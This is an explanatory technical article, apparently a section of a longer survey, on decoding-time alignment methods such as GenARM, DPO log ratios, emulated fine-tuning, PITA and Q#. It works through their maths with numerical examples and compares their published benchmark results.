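new probability of a token ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) · π_r(token | prefix)^w

Running each model once scores all the candidates. The loss fits the reward β_r · log π_r to the labels, so a weight of w corresponds to η = β_r/w. In their experiment on chatbot replies, Xu and colleagues used β_r = 0.05 and w = 1, so η = 0.05 on the scale of the Bradley–Terry rewards, which is strong guidance.

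A log probability seems a restrictive form for a reward. It can never be positive, and the probabilities of all responses have to sum to one. Xu and colleagues prove that nothing is lost. Their proof, with β_r = 1, goes as follows:

1. Take any reward r(x,y) and define π_r(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / S(x), where S(x) is the sum of exp(r(x,z)) over all possible responses z. These are probabilities, since they are positive and sum to one.
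2. Taking logarithms gives log π_r(y|x) = r(x,y) − log S(x). The new reward differs from the original only by an amount that depends on the prompt.
3. Such an amount changes neither the predicted labels nor the ideal distribution π*.
4. Any probability distribution over responses is a product of next-token probabilities, so log π_r(y|x) is a sum of token scores.

For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 3 and 1, their probabilities under π_r are 0.88 and 0.12. The log probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13, which still differ by 2. The proof assumes that S(x) is finite, which is true if responses have a maximum length. Each set of equivalent rewards also has only one such π_r. If the log probabilities of two distributions differed by a constant, one set of probabilities would be a multiple of the other, and both can sum to one only if the multiple is one. For other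 values of β_r, the same argument works with r/β_r in place of r.

### Why GenARM's sampling is not exact

The theorem concerns the rewards of whole responses. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that their guide can steer a frozen model towards any distribution an ordinary reward model can reach is true for the product of the two models' probabilities over whole responses. Their decoding rule instead multiplies the probabilities one token at a time and rescales at every step, which generally gives a different distribution.

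A two-token response is enough to show this. Let η = 1 and β_r = 1. The first token is a or b, and the reference model and the guide both give each a probability of 0.5. The second token is c or d. After a, both models give c probability 0.9 and d probability 0.1. After b, the reference model gives the same probabilities, but the guide gives c probability 0.1 and d probability 0.9.

| Response | Reference model | Guide | Product | Exact target | GenARM's rule |
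|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 81% | 49.4% |
| a d | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1% | 0.6% |
| b c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 9% | 25% |
| b d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 9% | 25% |

The exact target is the product, rescaled once over all four responses, and its responses begin with "a" 82% of the time. GenARM's rule gives both options 0.5 × 0.5 at the first step, so its responses begin with "a" 50% of the time.

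The guide's probabilities are correct as a reward. The guide gives "a c" and "b d" the same score, which means annotators would prefer each half the time. But its score for the first token doesn't reflect that the reference model writes the good ending 90% of the time after a and only 10% of the time after b. By construction, π_r gives a token a probability proportional to the sum of exp(r) over all the responses that could follow, so every continuation counts equally, however unlikely the reference model is to write it. The soft value instead weights each continuation by its probability under the reference model.

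The decoding rule would be exact for a different guide, one that gives "a" a probability of 0.82 at the first step and leaves the second step as it is. But that guide would score whole responses wrongly, because it would predict that annotators prefer "a c" to "b d" 82% of the time. So the decoding rule can express the exact guide, but in this example training on the labels produces a different one, and more preference pairs would not change that.

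*PoEM* (2026), a method for predicting the result of reinforcement learning by combining existing models, gives the exact correction for rules of this kind. At each step, the rule divides the products of the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The correct probability of a response is the rule's probability multiplied by the sum from each step of that response, then divided by the corresponding sum over whole responses. In the example, the sum is 0.5 at the first step, 0.82 after a and 0.18 after b, and the sum over whole responses is 0.25. The probability of responses that begin with a must therefore be multiplied by 0.5 × 0.82/0.25 = 1.64, which raises it from 50% to 82%.

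The same distortion appears when a program forbids certain tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be 1. The sequences 001, 010 and 100 should be equally likely. If the program only blocks digits that would make the constraint impossible to meet, the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sequence 100 therefore comes up half the time, even though two of the three valid sequences start with 0.

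In *PoEM*'s tests on real text, which used 96-token responses, correcting the samples for this distortion barely changed their reward. In all six settings, the corrected distribution was further from the model that the method was trying to predict. Those combinations of models are not GenARM guides, but the result suggests that an exact product does not guarantee better text. The distortion should be largest where the reference model tends to follow a promising opening with a poor continuation, as it does after b.

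### The token score as an advantage

Xu and colleagues also interpret log π_r as an advantage function. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the situation in which the agent takes it. Under this interpretation, a token's score covers its effect on the rest of the response as well as its immediate quality.

The idea comes from *Contrastive Preference Learning* by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), who worked mainly on simulated robots. They assume that people judge behaviour by its regret, the amount of value lost by not acting optimally, rather than by the sum of its rewards. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, a robot moving towards the goal and one moving away from it both score zero until one of them arrives, yet people clearly prefer the first. Total regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed.

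They then use a known result about agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. For such an agent, the advantage of an action equals α times the log probability with which the optimal policy chooses it, where α is the size of the bonus. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula removes both the reward and the advantage, and leaves a loss on the policy alone:

−log σ(α · Σ log π(preferred behaviour) − α · Σ log π(other behaviour))

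Without discounting of later steps, this loss is the same as GenARM's, with α in place of β_r. Hejna and colleagues use the trained policy to control the robot, while Xu and colleagues use what is in effect the same policy to reweight another model.

In text generation, this interpretation doesn't require a new assumption about annotators. The value of a token is the value of the prefix it creates, so when we add up the advantages along a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for both responses in a pair, so regret and reward predict the same labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that if people judge by regret, the function that a standard method learns from their preferences is approximately an advantage function, even when its users call it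 a reward.

However, log π_r is the advantage for an agent that starts with no reference model and treats all continuations as equally available. In the example above, a and b have equal advantages for that agent, but a is the better choice for a guide that steers the reference model. So the interpretation explains why GenARM's token scores depend on the text that could follow, but that text may not be what the reference model would write.

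Hejna and colleagues also note that, with a finite dataset, many policies fit the labels equally well, and some of them give high probability to actions that never appear in the data. Each pair constrains only the gap between two log probabilities, so both can fall together while other actions gain probability. To counter this, they multiply the second sum in the loss by a number between 0 and 1, so that policies that keep both behaviours likely have a lower loss. GenARM's loss has no such term.

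A few months earlier, Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, had removed the reward model in another way, partly because errors in a reward model pass into everything trained on it. Reinforcement learning usually computes values from rewards, but their method computes rewards from values. An action's reward is its value minus the expected value of the next situation. The method then trains the value function directly, using the Bradley–Terry loss on these implied rewards and a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. When the whole response counts as a single action, the method reduces to direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed at the same time for language models.

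### The log ratio of a tuned and an untuned model

DPO puts the reference model into the reward. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(x,y) = η · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO replaces π* with the model in training, π_θ, and fits the result to the labels:

−log σ(η · log(π_θ/π_ref)(preferred response) − η · log(π_θ/π_ref)(other response))

The result is a fine-tuned language model that also gives every token a score, the log of the ratio between its tuned and untuned probabilities. If training succeeds perfectly, η times this score is the soft value of the token minus the soft value of the prefix. The prefix's soft value is the same for all candidates, so this is the exact score. With the reference model and labels of the earlier example, the probability of a after DPO would be 0.82, and the ratios at the first step would be 1.64 for a and 0.36 for b.

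Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by these ratios gives back the tuned model, so it is simpler to sample from that model directly. The ratios become useful as a guide when one applies them to a different base model, changes their strength, or uses them on their own.

**A different base model.** *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* takes the ratio from a small pair of models and applies it to a large one:

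new probability of a token ∝ large base model · (small tuned model / small base model)

Suppose someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large base model has learned the answer but doesn't reliably respond to the question asked, so it gives his year of birth a probability of 0.5, Paris 0.4 and another city 0.1. The small base model gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a city but not which city is right, so it gives 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. Dividing the small tuned model's probabilities by the small base model's gives ratios of 0.04 for the year and 1.96 for each city. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives Paris a probability of 78%.

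The tuned model doesn't have to come from DPO, because any tuned model is optimal for the reward defined by its log ratio. The experiments used models such as Llama 2 Chat, which developers tuned with example answers and human feedback.

For a new base model, the product over whole responses is again the exact solution for that reward, but the token-by-token version is an approximation. As with value models, the scores are nearly right only if the large model would finish the text much as the small one would.

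**A different strength.** Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from a model tuned with one value of η and imitate what tuning with another value would have produced. They raise the ratio to a power λ:

new probability of a token ∝ π_ref · (tuned model / π_ref)^λ

In practice, one adds λ times the tuned model's raw scores to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. Setting λ = 0 gives exactly the reference model, and λ = 1 gives exactly the tuned model. For any other λ, mixing over whole responses gives exactly the ideal distribution for η/λ, while mixing token by token only approximates it.

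For example, suppose that token A always leads to a reward of 0.5, token B leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the reference model chooses each token half the time. A perfectly tuned model with η = 0.5 chooses B 61% of the time. Doubling the strength with λ = 2 raises this to 70%, but a model tuned with η = 0.25 would choose B 79% of the time. The power rule falls short because it only multiplies the tuned model's existing scores, while the true soft value of B rises with stronger guidance, since a stronger guide reaches the reward of 1 more often after B.

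Liu and colleagues use the method mainly to find a good strength. Training a model at that strength then avoids running two models for every token. Large values of λ can make the output less coherent. When they asked the model for help making a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0, a clear warning at λ = 1, and a warning that began to lose coherence at λ = 10.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) drops the reference model's probability from the product and chooses the token with the highest log ratio. It does this because even a perfect π* can give the worse of two responses a higher probability. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than another, and η = 0.5. Compared with the reference model, π* raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one by a factor of 7.4. If the reference model was ten times more likely to write the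 worse response, π* is still more likely to write that one.

Using the ratio alone would produce gibberish, though. A word that the grammar requires might go from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, while an irrelevant word that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10. Berdoz and colleagues therefore consider only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Their method searches greedily for a high reward rather than trying to approximate π*, and it relies mainly on this filter to keep the text fluent. It also needs a tuned copy of the model, so it doesn't avoid fine-tuning.

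One advantage of the log ratio over GenARM's score is that an untrained guide has no effect. Before preference training, the tuned and untuned models are identical, so every ratio is 1. In the chatbot experiment of Xu and colleagues, GenARM's guide started as a copy of the reference model. With w = 1, that untrained guide would square the reference model's probabilities and rescale them, turning 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06. Likely tokens would become even likelier for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences, and some of this effect probably remains after training.

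### Reusing a guide and combining preferences

Neither prefix-level training nor GenARM uses the reference model's probabilities in its loss, so the same guide can be used with a different reference model without new rollouts or labels. Xu and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter guide to steer models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. However, GenARM and log-ratio guides only work if the models share a vocabulary, because they multiply probabilities token by token.

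Separate guides can also work together. Someone who wants replies that are both helpful and harmless can train one GenARM guide on each kind of label and multiply their probabilities, with an exponent for each guide that sets its importance:

new probability of a token ∝ π_ref · (helpfulness guide)^w₁ · (harmlessness guide)^w₂

Changing the balance requires no further training. Emulated fine-tuning can mix the log ratios of several tuned models in a similar way.

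Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, point out that every additional preference adds another model to run at each step, and that guides trained separately may conflict when combined. PARM is a single autoregressive reward model that takes the desired preference weights, say 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, as an input. It uses low-rank adaptation, a common technique that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small correction to them. In PARM, the correction is a product of three matrices, B·W·A. The small middle matrix W has one part common to all preferences and another that depends on the chosen preference weights. During decoding, PARM follows GenARM's rule with one guide, however many preferences there are.

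*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) argues that PARM still keeps separate parameters for each preference and that what they learn can become entangled. UniARM computes one set of internal features for all preferences, then scales and shifts each feature by amounts that depend on the weight given to each preference. Its loss combines the weighted sum of GenARM's losses on the labels for each preference with the same loss on an overall label for the chosen balance.

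Few datasets contain a label for every balance of preferences, so Xie and colleagues generate the labels with existing reward models. These models score both responses on each preference, and the response with the higher weighted total is labeled as the better one. The guide still learns only from comparisons, and no reward model runs during decoding. But if the reward models rank two responses incorrectly, the label is wrong, so the direct route still depends on reward models in this case.

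*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as input. It trains an autoregressive reward model whose token scores depend on both the image and the prompt, and uses it to guide a frozen model that answers questions about pictures.

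## How does PITA learn a guide from fresh comparisons?

In PITA, the method of Bobbili and colleagues, the reference model completes the same prefix several times, an annotator or an automatic judge compares the completions, and the guide trains on the results. These new comparisons reflect how the reference model would finish a given prefix. The scores from GenARM and the prefix-trained guides don't, because those guides learn from existing responses. PITA uses Q#'s formula for the soft value but replaces the reward with the probability of winning a comparison.

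### Writing the reward as a win probability

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two rewards into a probability, and it also works in reverse. If a completion y beats another completion g with probability p, then

r(y) = r(g) + log(p/(1 − p))

The last term is the log-odds of winning. A completion that beats g 88% of the time has a reward 2 higher than g's. If g is the same in every comparison, the win probabilities give every other completion's reward relative to r(g), which remains unknown.

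The soft value of a token a after a prefix s is η times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/η) over the reference model's rollouts. For each rollout, the formula above gives

exp(r(y)/η) = exp(r(g)/η) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/η)

The first factor is the same for every rollout, so it comes out of the average:

Q(s,a) = r(g) + η · log(average of (p/(1 − p))^(1/η))

This is the main identity behind PITA. The unknown r(g) adds the same amount to the soft value of every candidate token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

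π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · (average of (p/(1 − p))^(1/η) over rollouts from s followed by a)

With η = 1, a token's weight is the average odds that its completions beat g. A smaller η strengthens the guidance, which gives the best completions much more influence. With η = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, so a completion that wins 88% of the time counts about 500 million times as much as one that wins half the time.

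### Why every candidate needs the same opponent

The unknown reward cancels only if all the candidate tokens are compared with the same g, so g has to be a completion of s, not of s followed by the candidate. Suppose each candidate were instead compared with a completion that began with that candidate. If every completion of a had a reward of 5 and every completion of b had a reward of 1, both tokens would win half of their comparisons, and the guide would score them equally even though a is much better.

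Drawing a new opponent at random for each comparison would also distort the scores. Suppose the opponents have rewards of 0 and 4, equally often. A completion with a reward of 2 then wins 50% of its comparisons, and one with a reward of 4 wins 74%. The log-odds of these win rates are 0 and 1.05, so a reward gap of 2 is measured as about 1. Averaging the log-odds over opponents, instead of the wins, would give the right gap, but it requires estimating the win probability against each opponent separately, and a label records only a win or a loss.

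Bobbili and colleagues therefore use the reference model's greedy completion of s, g, which is the text it produces by always taking the most likely next token. Each prefix has only one such completion, unless two tokens are exactly tied, so the classifier doesn't need g as an input. The completion doesn't have to be good, since its reward cancels. Their proof defines a new reward, r(y) − r(g), which predicts the same preferences as the original. The probability that y beats g is then σ of this new reward.

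The opponent is the greedy completion of the current prefix, so it changes only when the model writes a token other than the most likely one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this change does no harm, because it shifts the scores of all candidates at the new prefix equally. But scores from different prefixes aren't comparable. Completions that win 70% of the time against a poor greedy completion may be worse than completions that win 40% of the time against a good one.

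### The training loop

Each round of PITA works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the response and let the current guided model write everything up to it.
2. Let the reference model complete this prefix greedily.
3. Let the reference model complete the same prefix M more times, by sampling and without guidance.
4. Compare each sample with the greedy completion, and label it 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.
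5. Repeat this for N prefixes and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
6. Fit a classifier to all the data, so that it predicts from a prefix how likely a sampled completion is to win.
7. Use the classifier to build a new guided model, and start again.

The loss for a label o and a predicted probability p̂ is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier:

−o · log p̂ − (1 − o) · log(1 − p̂)

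If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of winning, the loss is 0.11 after a win and 2.30 after a loss.

Apart from the comparisons, this is almost the same loop as in Q#:

| Step | Q# | PITA |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a prefix | The current guided model writes up to a random position | The same |
| Finishing the text | The reference model samples one completion | The reference model writes one greedy completion and samples M others |
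| Labelling | The reward of the completion | 1 if the sample beats the greedy completion, 0 if it loses |
| Storing | The reward, with every prefix from the switching point onwards | The label, with the prefix where the completions began |
| Fitting | Predict how likely each reward is | Predict the average probability of winning |
| Weighting a token | Average of exp(r/η) over the predicted rewards | Predicted odds of winning, to the power 1/η |

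When the reward is 1 or 0, Zhou and colleagues use the same loss as PITA, with the reward in place of the win label. For grade-school mathematics, both methods used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to guide Llama 3 8B, trained the guide from scratch in each round, and stopped after two rounds. PITA also uses Q#'s method for scoring the 20 most likely tokens in one pass. The guide takes all 20 as input together, and a modified attention mask lets each candidate draw on the prefix but not on the other candidates.

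Q# and PITA store different data because their labels differ. In Q#, the reward scores the finished text, so Q# can pair it with any prefix that the reference model went on to complete. In PITA, a label records whether a completion beat the greedy completion of one particular prefix. If a prefix 50 tokens later has a different greedy completion, reusing the label there would be a mistake, because that prefix's labels would then mix comparisons against different greedy completions. Q# therefore gets many training examples from each completion, while PITA gets M labels at one prefix.

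In one experiment, the task was to find the way through a star-shaped graph, in which several paths leave the centre and only one leads to the goal. Bobbili and colleagues used the correct path as the opponent instead of the greedy completion, and labelled correct paths 1 and incorrect ones 0. Q# trained on the same labels, so comparing it with PITA here provides little evidence about learning from preferences as opposed to rewards.

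### The average win probability

The exact rule requires the average of (p/(1 − p))^(1/η) over completions, but PITA's classifier predicts the average of p. Bobbili and colleagues call the substitution "certainty equivalence", because it treats a token as if all its completions had the same, average chance of winning. They don't write out the resulting decoding rule, but putting the average p̄ into the exact formula gives

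new probability of a token ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) · (p̄/(1 − p̄))^(1/η)

The shortcut is correct if all completions of a token are equally likely to win, but it can be very inaccurate if they vary. Suppose every completion of token a wins with probability 0.5, while completions of token b win with probability 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. Both tokens have an average win probability of 0.5, so the shortcut gives both a weight of 1.

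With η = 1, the exact weight of a is also 1. For b, the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the good completions and 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the bad ones, so its exact weight is their average, 4.56. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 50%, the exact guide raises b's to 82%, while the shortcut leaves it at 50%.

As in the tree that Zhou and colleagues used to argue against mean-value guidance, b is the better choice because the guide also acts on later tokens. If a single later token determines whether b's completion is good or bad, both rules pick a good completion 99% of the time. The final response then beats the original opponent 82% of the time with the exact rule, 70% with the shortcut and 50% without a guide.

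The shortcut has a second problem, which is that the reward of the greedy completion no longer cancels. Keep the same completions of a and b but change the opponent:

| Reward of the greedy completion | Win probability, a | Average win probability, b | Shortcut, η = 1 | Exact rule, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 below a's | 0.90 | 0.74 | a by 3.1 to 1 | b by 4.6 to 1 |
| Equal to a's | 0.50 | 0.50 | Even | b by 4.6 to 1 |
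| 2.2 above a's | 0.10 | 0.26 | b by 3.1 to 1 | b by 4.6 to 1 |

Against a weak opponent, improving b's already good completions barely raises its win rate, because a win probability can't exceed 1, while its bad completions still lose many comparisons. b's win rate depends mostly on its good completions when the opponent is strong. So the shortcut is too cautious when the greedy completion is poor and closer to the exact rule when it is good. The opponent's quality doesn't matter under the theorem, but with the shortcut it can determine which token the guide favours.

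Training on more comparisons wouldn't fix this. Completions of a and completions of b both win half the time, so a classifier that learns only from prefixes and labels can't tell the two tokens apart. One could estimate each completion's own win probability by comparing it with the opponent many times, but that takes many more labels. Or one could train a model that reads whole completions and learns which kinds tend to win, then average its exponentiated log-odds over rollouts. That would come close to the exact rule, but it is the two-stage route again. Q# doesn't have this difficulty when the reward is known, because it records the reward of every completion.

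### When the better answer always wins

In mathematics, a correct answer is always preferred to a wrong one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no finite gap in reward gives a preference probability of exactly 1, so the fitted gap has to grow without limit. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that the policy then overfits, regardless of the weight on the KL divergence.

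If all correct answers are equally good and all wrong answers are equally bad, then as the gap between correct and wrong grows, wrong completions drop out of the average in the exact token rule. A token's weight becomes proportional to its chance of leading to a correct answer. If that chance is 40% for one token and 20% for another, the rule favours the first by 2 to 1. This is the rule that FUDGE uses, and it does not depend on η. A perfect guide would therefore give only correct answers, even if η were set to keep the guidance weak.

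The shortcut keeps η, but it can favour the better token much too strongly. Suppose a judge picks at random when both answers are correct or both are wrong. If the greedy completion is correct, a sample can at best tie with it, and the two tokens have average win probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If the greedy completion is wrong, the averages are 0.7 and 0.6. With η = 1, the shortcut favours the better token by 2.25 to 1 in the first case and 1.56 to 1 in the second, which is close to the exact 2 to 1. With η = 0.1, the value that Zhou and colleagues used for Q#, the ratios are about 3,300 to 1 and 83 to 1. Such a guide nearly always picks the token with the higher score, so small errors in the classifier matter more.

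### Is the classifier a reward model under another name?

For finished responses, training PITA's guide amounts to training a reward model. The log-odds of beating a fixed opponent equal the reward minus a constant, and the constant makes no difference. PITA's loss is also the same as the Bradley–Terry loss with the opponent's score set to zero. In their theoretical analysis, Bobbili and colleagues assume that the reward is a sum of known features of the text, Φ(y), weighted by θ. They set the features of the greedy completion to zero, which makes the probability of winning σ(θ · Φ(y)), so fitting θ to the labels fits a reward model.

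For prefixes, however, the classifier is a value model. It predicts how well the reference model will finish a text compared with the same model's greedy completion. A new reference model changes both the sampled and the greedy completions, so the old predictions may be wrong, as with other value models.

The classifier also makes sense without the Bradley–Terry model, since the probability of winning exists even if no reward function explains people's choices. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If C is the greedy completion, B beats it 70% of the time and A beats it 30% of the time. PITA can fit these labels perfectly. Under the rewards these labels imply, 84% of annotators would prefer B to A, but 70% actually prefer A. A reward model trained on all three pairs would fit them badly, which would at least reveal the problem. PITA compares samples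 only with the greedy completion, never with one another, so its data at a single prefix can't contradict the Bradley–Terry model.

One could avoid the assumption by maximizing the probability of winning. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives this objective for IPO, a fine-tuning method related to DPO. The objective is the average probability of beating an opponent drawn from a fixed distribution, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats it as one of a family of objectives that each maximize an increasing function of the win probability. Using the log-odds gives the standard objective behind DPO, and using the probability unchanged gives IPO. Both objectives replace the reward with a function of the win probability, so we still have to decide how much better a 90% chance of winning is than a 50%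 chance, even without a reward model.

IPO's objective replaces the odds in the guide with exp(p/η). In the example with a and b, the exact guide for this objective still favours b, but only by 1.08 to 1 with η = 1. The objective also avoids infinite rewards, because the reward for a certain win is only 1 higher than for a certain loss. IPO's loss has a similar effect, because it pulls the gap between the two responses' log ratios towards a fixed target, 1/(2η), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

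However, PITA would then have to keep the same opponent for the whole response. If the opponent, which is the greedy completion, changed halfway through, the guide would start to maximize something different. Suppose one completion is as good as the opponent and another has a reward 2.2 higher. Their win probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, a gap of 0.4. Against an opponent with a reward 2.2 lower, they are 0.9 and 0.99, a gap of only 0.09. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds gap is 2.2 in both cases, so PITA relies on that model whenever the opponent changes.

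PITA comes closest to Q# when a win counts as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0. The classifier's prediction can then be used directly in Q#'s formula for right-or-wrong rewards, which gives a token the weight p̄ · exp(1/η) + 1 − p̄. With a fixed opponent, this weight is exact if the same completion always gets the same label. If annotators disagree, the weight is too optimistic, in the way Levine described for outcomes that an agent can't control. With η = 1, both a and b get a weight of 1.86, even though the wins after a depend only on which annotator judges the text, and no choice of later tokens can make them more likely.

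## Which route did better when they were tested?

In most published comparisons, guides trained directly on preference pairs beat guides derived from a fitted reward model. But the developers of direct methods ran nearly all of them, and some of the reward-model baselines look weak. In the closest comparison, Bobbili and colleagues tested PITA against two versions of Q#, one using the true reward and the other using a reward model fitted to preference pairs.

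### PITA and Q# on grade-school mathematics

The main experiment used GSM8K, with 7,500 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Llama 3 8B was the reference model, and the guides and the reward model each had 1 billion parameters. The labels always favoured a correct answer over a wrong one. When both answers were right or both were wrong, a mathematics model chose between them.

| System | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, majority of eight | KL divergence |
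|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 69.1% | 85.8% | – |
| Q#, true reward | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
| Q#, learned reward | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |

With one answer per problem, PITA solved about 130 more test problems than Q# with the learned reward, far more than chance in the choice of test problems could explain. PITA also came within 17 problems of Q# with the true reward, a gap small enough to be chance. The figures for Q# with the true reward are identical to those Zhou and colleagues published, so they probably come from that earlier paper and not from a new run.

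When the model answers each problem eight times and the most common answer counts, PITA's lead over the unguided model shrinks from 8 points to 0.4 (about five problems), so the guide adds almost nothing. Bobbili and colleagues write that PITA is significantly better than the unguided model on both measures, but the second difference is too small to support this.

With the learned reward, single answers were about as accurate as the unguided model's, but majority-vote accuracy was nearly 8 points lower. Voting works well when the wrong answers are scattered, so the drop suggests that the guide steered many attempts at the same problem towards the same mistake.

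PITA also moved much further from the reference model. Roughly speaking, a typical response was 470 times as likely under PITA as under the reference model, compared with 14 times for Q# with the true reward. Bobbili and colleagues attribute this to the mathematics model that supplied some of the labels. Another possible cause is PITA's use of the average win probability, which can favour the better token far too strongly when η is small. Controlled decoding, which also relies on an average, had a very similar result in tests by Zhou and colleagues, with 77.8% accuracy at a KL divergence of 6.39.

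Stronger guidance is probably not the main reason for PITA's lead over the learned reward, though it might explain some of it, since the KL divergences differ. Q# with the true reward gained 9 points at almost the same KL divergence as Q# with the learned reward, so a small departure from the reference model is enough to improve results when the scores are right. Following the learned reward more strongly would probably not help, since following it weakly didn't.

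In a second version of the experiment, both methods used one round of training instead of two. PITA's accuracy fell slightly, to 74.8%, while Q# with the learned reward fell to 49.9%, well below the unguided model. The KL divergences were nearly equal this time, at 18.4 and 18.85, which means a typical response was about 100 million times as likely under either guided model as under the reference model.

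For the one-round version, Bobbili and colleagues also trained the reward model on half as much data, to keep the total for the reward model and the guide comparable to what the other methods used. We therefore can't tell how much of the 17-point drop came from the weaker reward model and how much from the missing round.

### Would a better reward model close the gap?

Testing Q# with the true reward shows how well the two-stage route could do with a perfect reward model. Its accuracy is 11 points higher than with the learned reward. To match PITA, Q# would need a reward model good enough to recover nearly nine-tenths of that difference, and even a perfect one would put it only slightly above PITA on this test.

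A better reward model seems to have been possible. In the version with the true reward, a 1-billion-parameter guide learned to predict from unfinished solutions whether the answer would be right, well enough to add 9 points. The reward model was the same size and had an easier task, because it could read the finished solution. Its weakness is therefore more likely due to its training data or settings than to its size.

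Bobbili and colleagues trained the reward model in only one way, with two amounts of data. They plot the scores it gave to correct and incorrect solutions and describe its training as brittle, but they don't report how often it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one. A developer would normally check this before building a guide, and would retrain the reward model if it did poorly. The results may show that reward models are hard to fit, as they argue, or only that this one was badly trained.

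They also report no repeated training runs or margins of error. The choice of test problems creates an estimated uncertainty of a little over 1 point in each accuracy. The variation between training runs is unknown, but it may well be large for the learned reward, because its accuracy changed so much between the two versions of the experiment.

### Film reviews

In the second experiment, TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, had to continue film reviews as positively as possible. It read the first 60 tokens of a review from IMDB and wrote up to 60 more. The true reward was a sentiment classifier's score, which usually lies between −3 and 3. Bobbili and colleagues created each preference pair by taking two continuations and marking the one with the higher score as preferred.

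| System | Average sentiment | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | −0.52 | – |
| Q#, true reward | 0.22 | 7.51 |
| Q#, learned reward | −0.44 | 5.22 |
| PITA | 0.01 | 7.27 |

PITA achieved 72% of the improvement that Q# did with the true reward, at about the same KL divergence. Q# with the learned reward achieved 11% of that improvement. In one example, a review began by complaining about the director Paul Mazursky. The unguided model went on to call the film "muddled and overly long", but the model guided by PITA praised the acting.

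This gap between PITA and the true reward is clearer than in mathematics, and it suggests that learning from comparisons instead of the scores themselves hurt PITA's performance.

It is harder to explain why the learned reward failed here than in mathematics. The labels had no noise, because they came directly from the classifier's scores, and a language model with 1 billion parameters should be able to learn which of two film reviews sounds more positive. Bobbili and colleagues suggest that reproducing the classifier takes much more preference data, and they acknowledge that the reward model seems to have learned poorly. A well-trained reward model might have brought Q# close to the result it got with the true reward, which would put it ahead of PITA.

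### Star graphs

In the third experiment, models had to find the one correct path through a star-shaped graph. A model trained in the ordinary way learns to choose the first step at random and then follow that path to its end, so with five paths it is right about a fifth of the time. Bobbili and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on 200,000 graphs, trained the guides on another 200,000, and tested them on 20,000.

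| Method | 2 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 5 | 3 paths, length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 49.94% | 19.80% | 33.24% |
| Q# | 99.90% | 97.00% | 98.62% |
| Controlled decoding | 99.94% | 98.62% | 99.52% |
| PITA | 99.97% | 99.70% | 99.93% |
| DPO (fine-tuning) | 37.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On the graphs with five paths, PITA failed about 60 times in 20,000 and Q# about 600 times. But the experiment can't show which route is better, because it had no version with a learned reward and all the guides trained on paths known to be right or wrong. Controlled decoding also beat Q# on all three kinds of graph, which suggests that details of training explain the methods' ranking.

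On this task, whether a method trained a separate guide or fine-tuned the original model mattered much more than whether it learned from comparisons or rewards. DPO, which fine-tuned the model directly on pairs of correct and incorrect paths, did worse than the untrained model because the probabilities it assigned collapsed towards zero.

All three experiments used reference models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. No one seems to have published an independent replication of PITA since it came out in 2025.

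### GenARM and ordinary reward models

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with methods that use an ordinary reward model. All the methods steered the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, the dataset of chatbot replies, and GPT-4 judged the results. The reward model, released with ARGS, also had 7 billion parameters and was reasonably good, ranking about 75% of held-out pairs correctly.

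| GenARM against | GenARM better | Tie | GenARM worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Transfer Q\* | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| DPO (fine-tuning) | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

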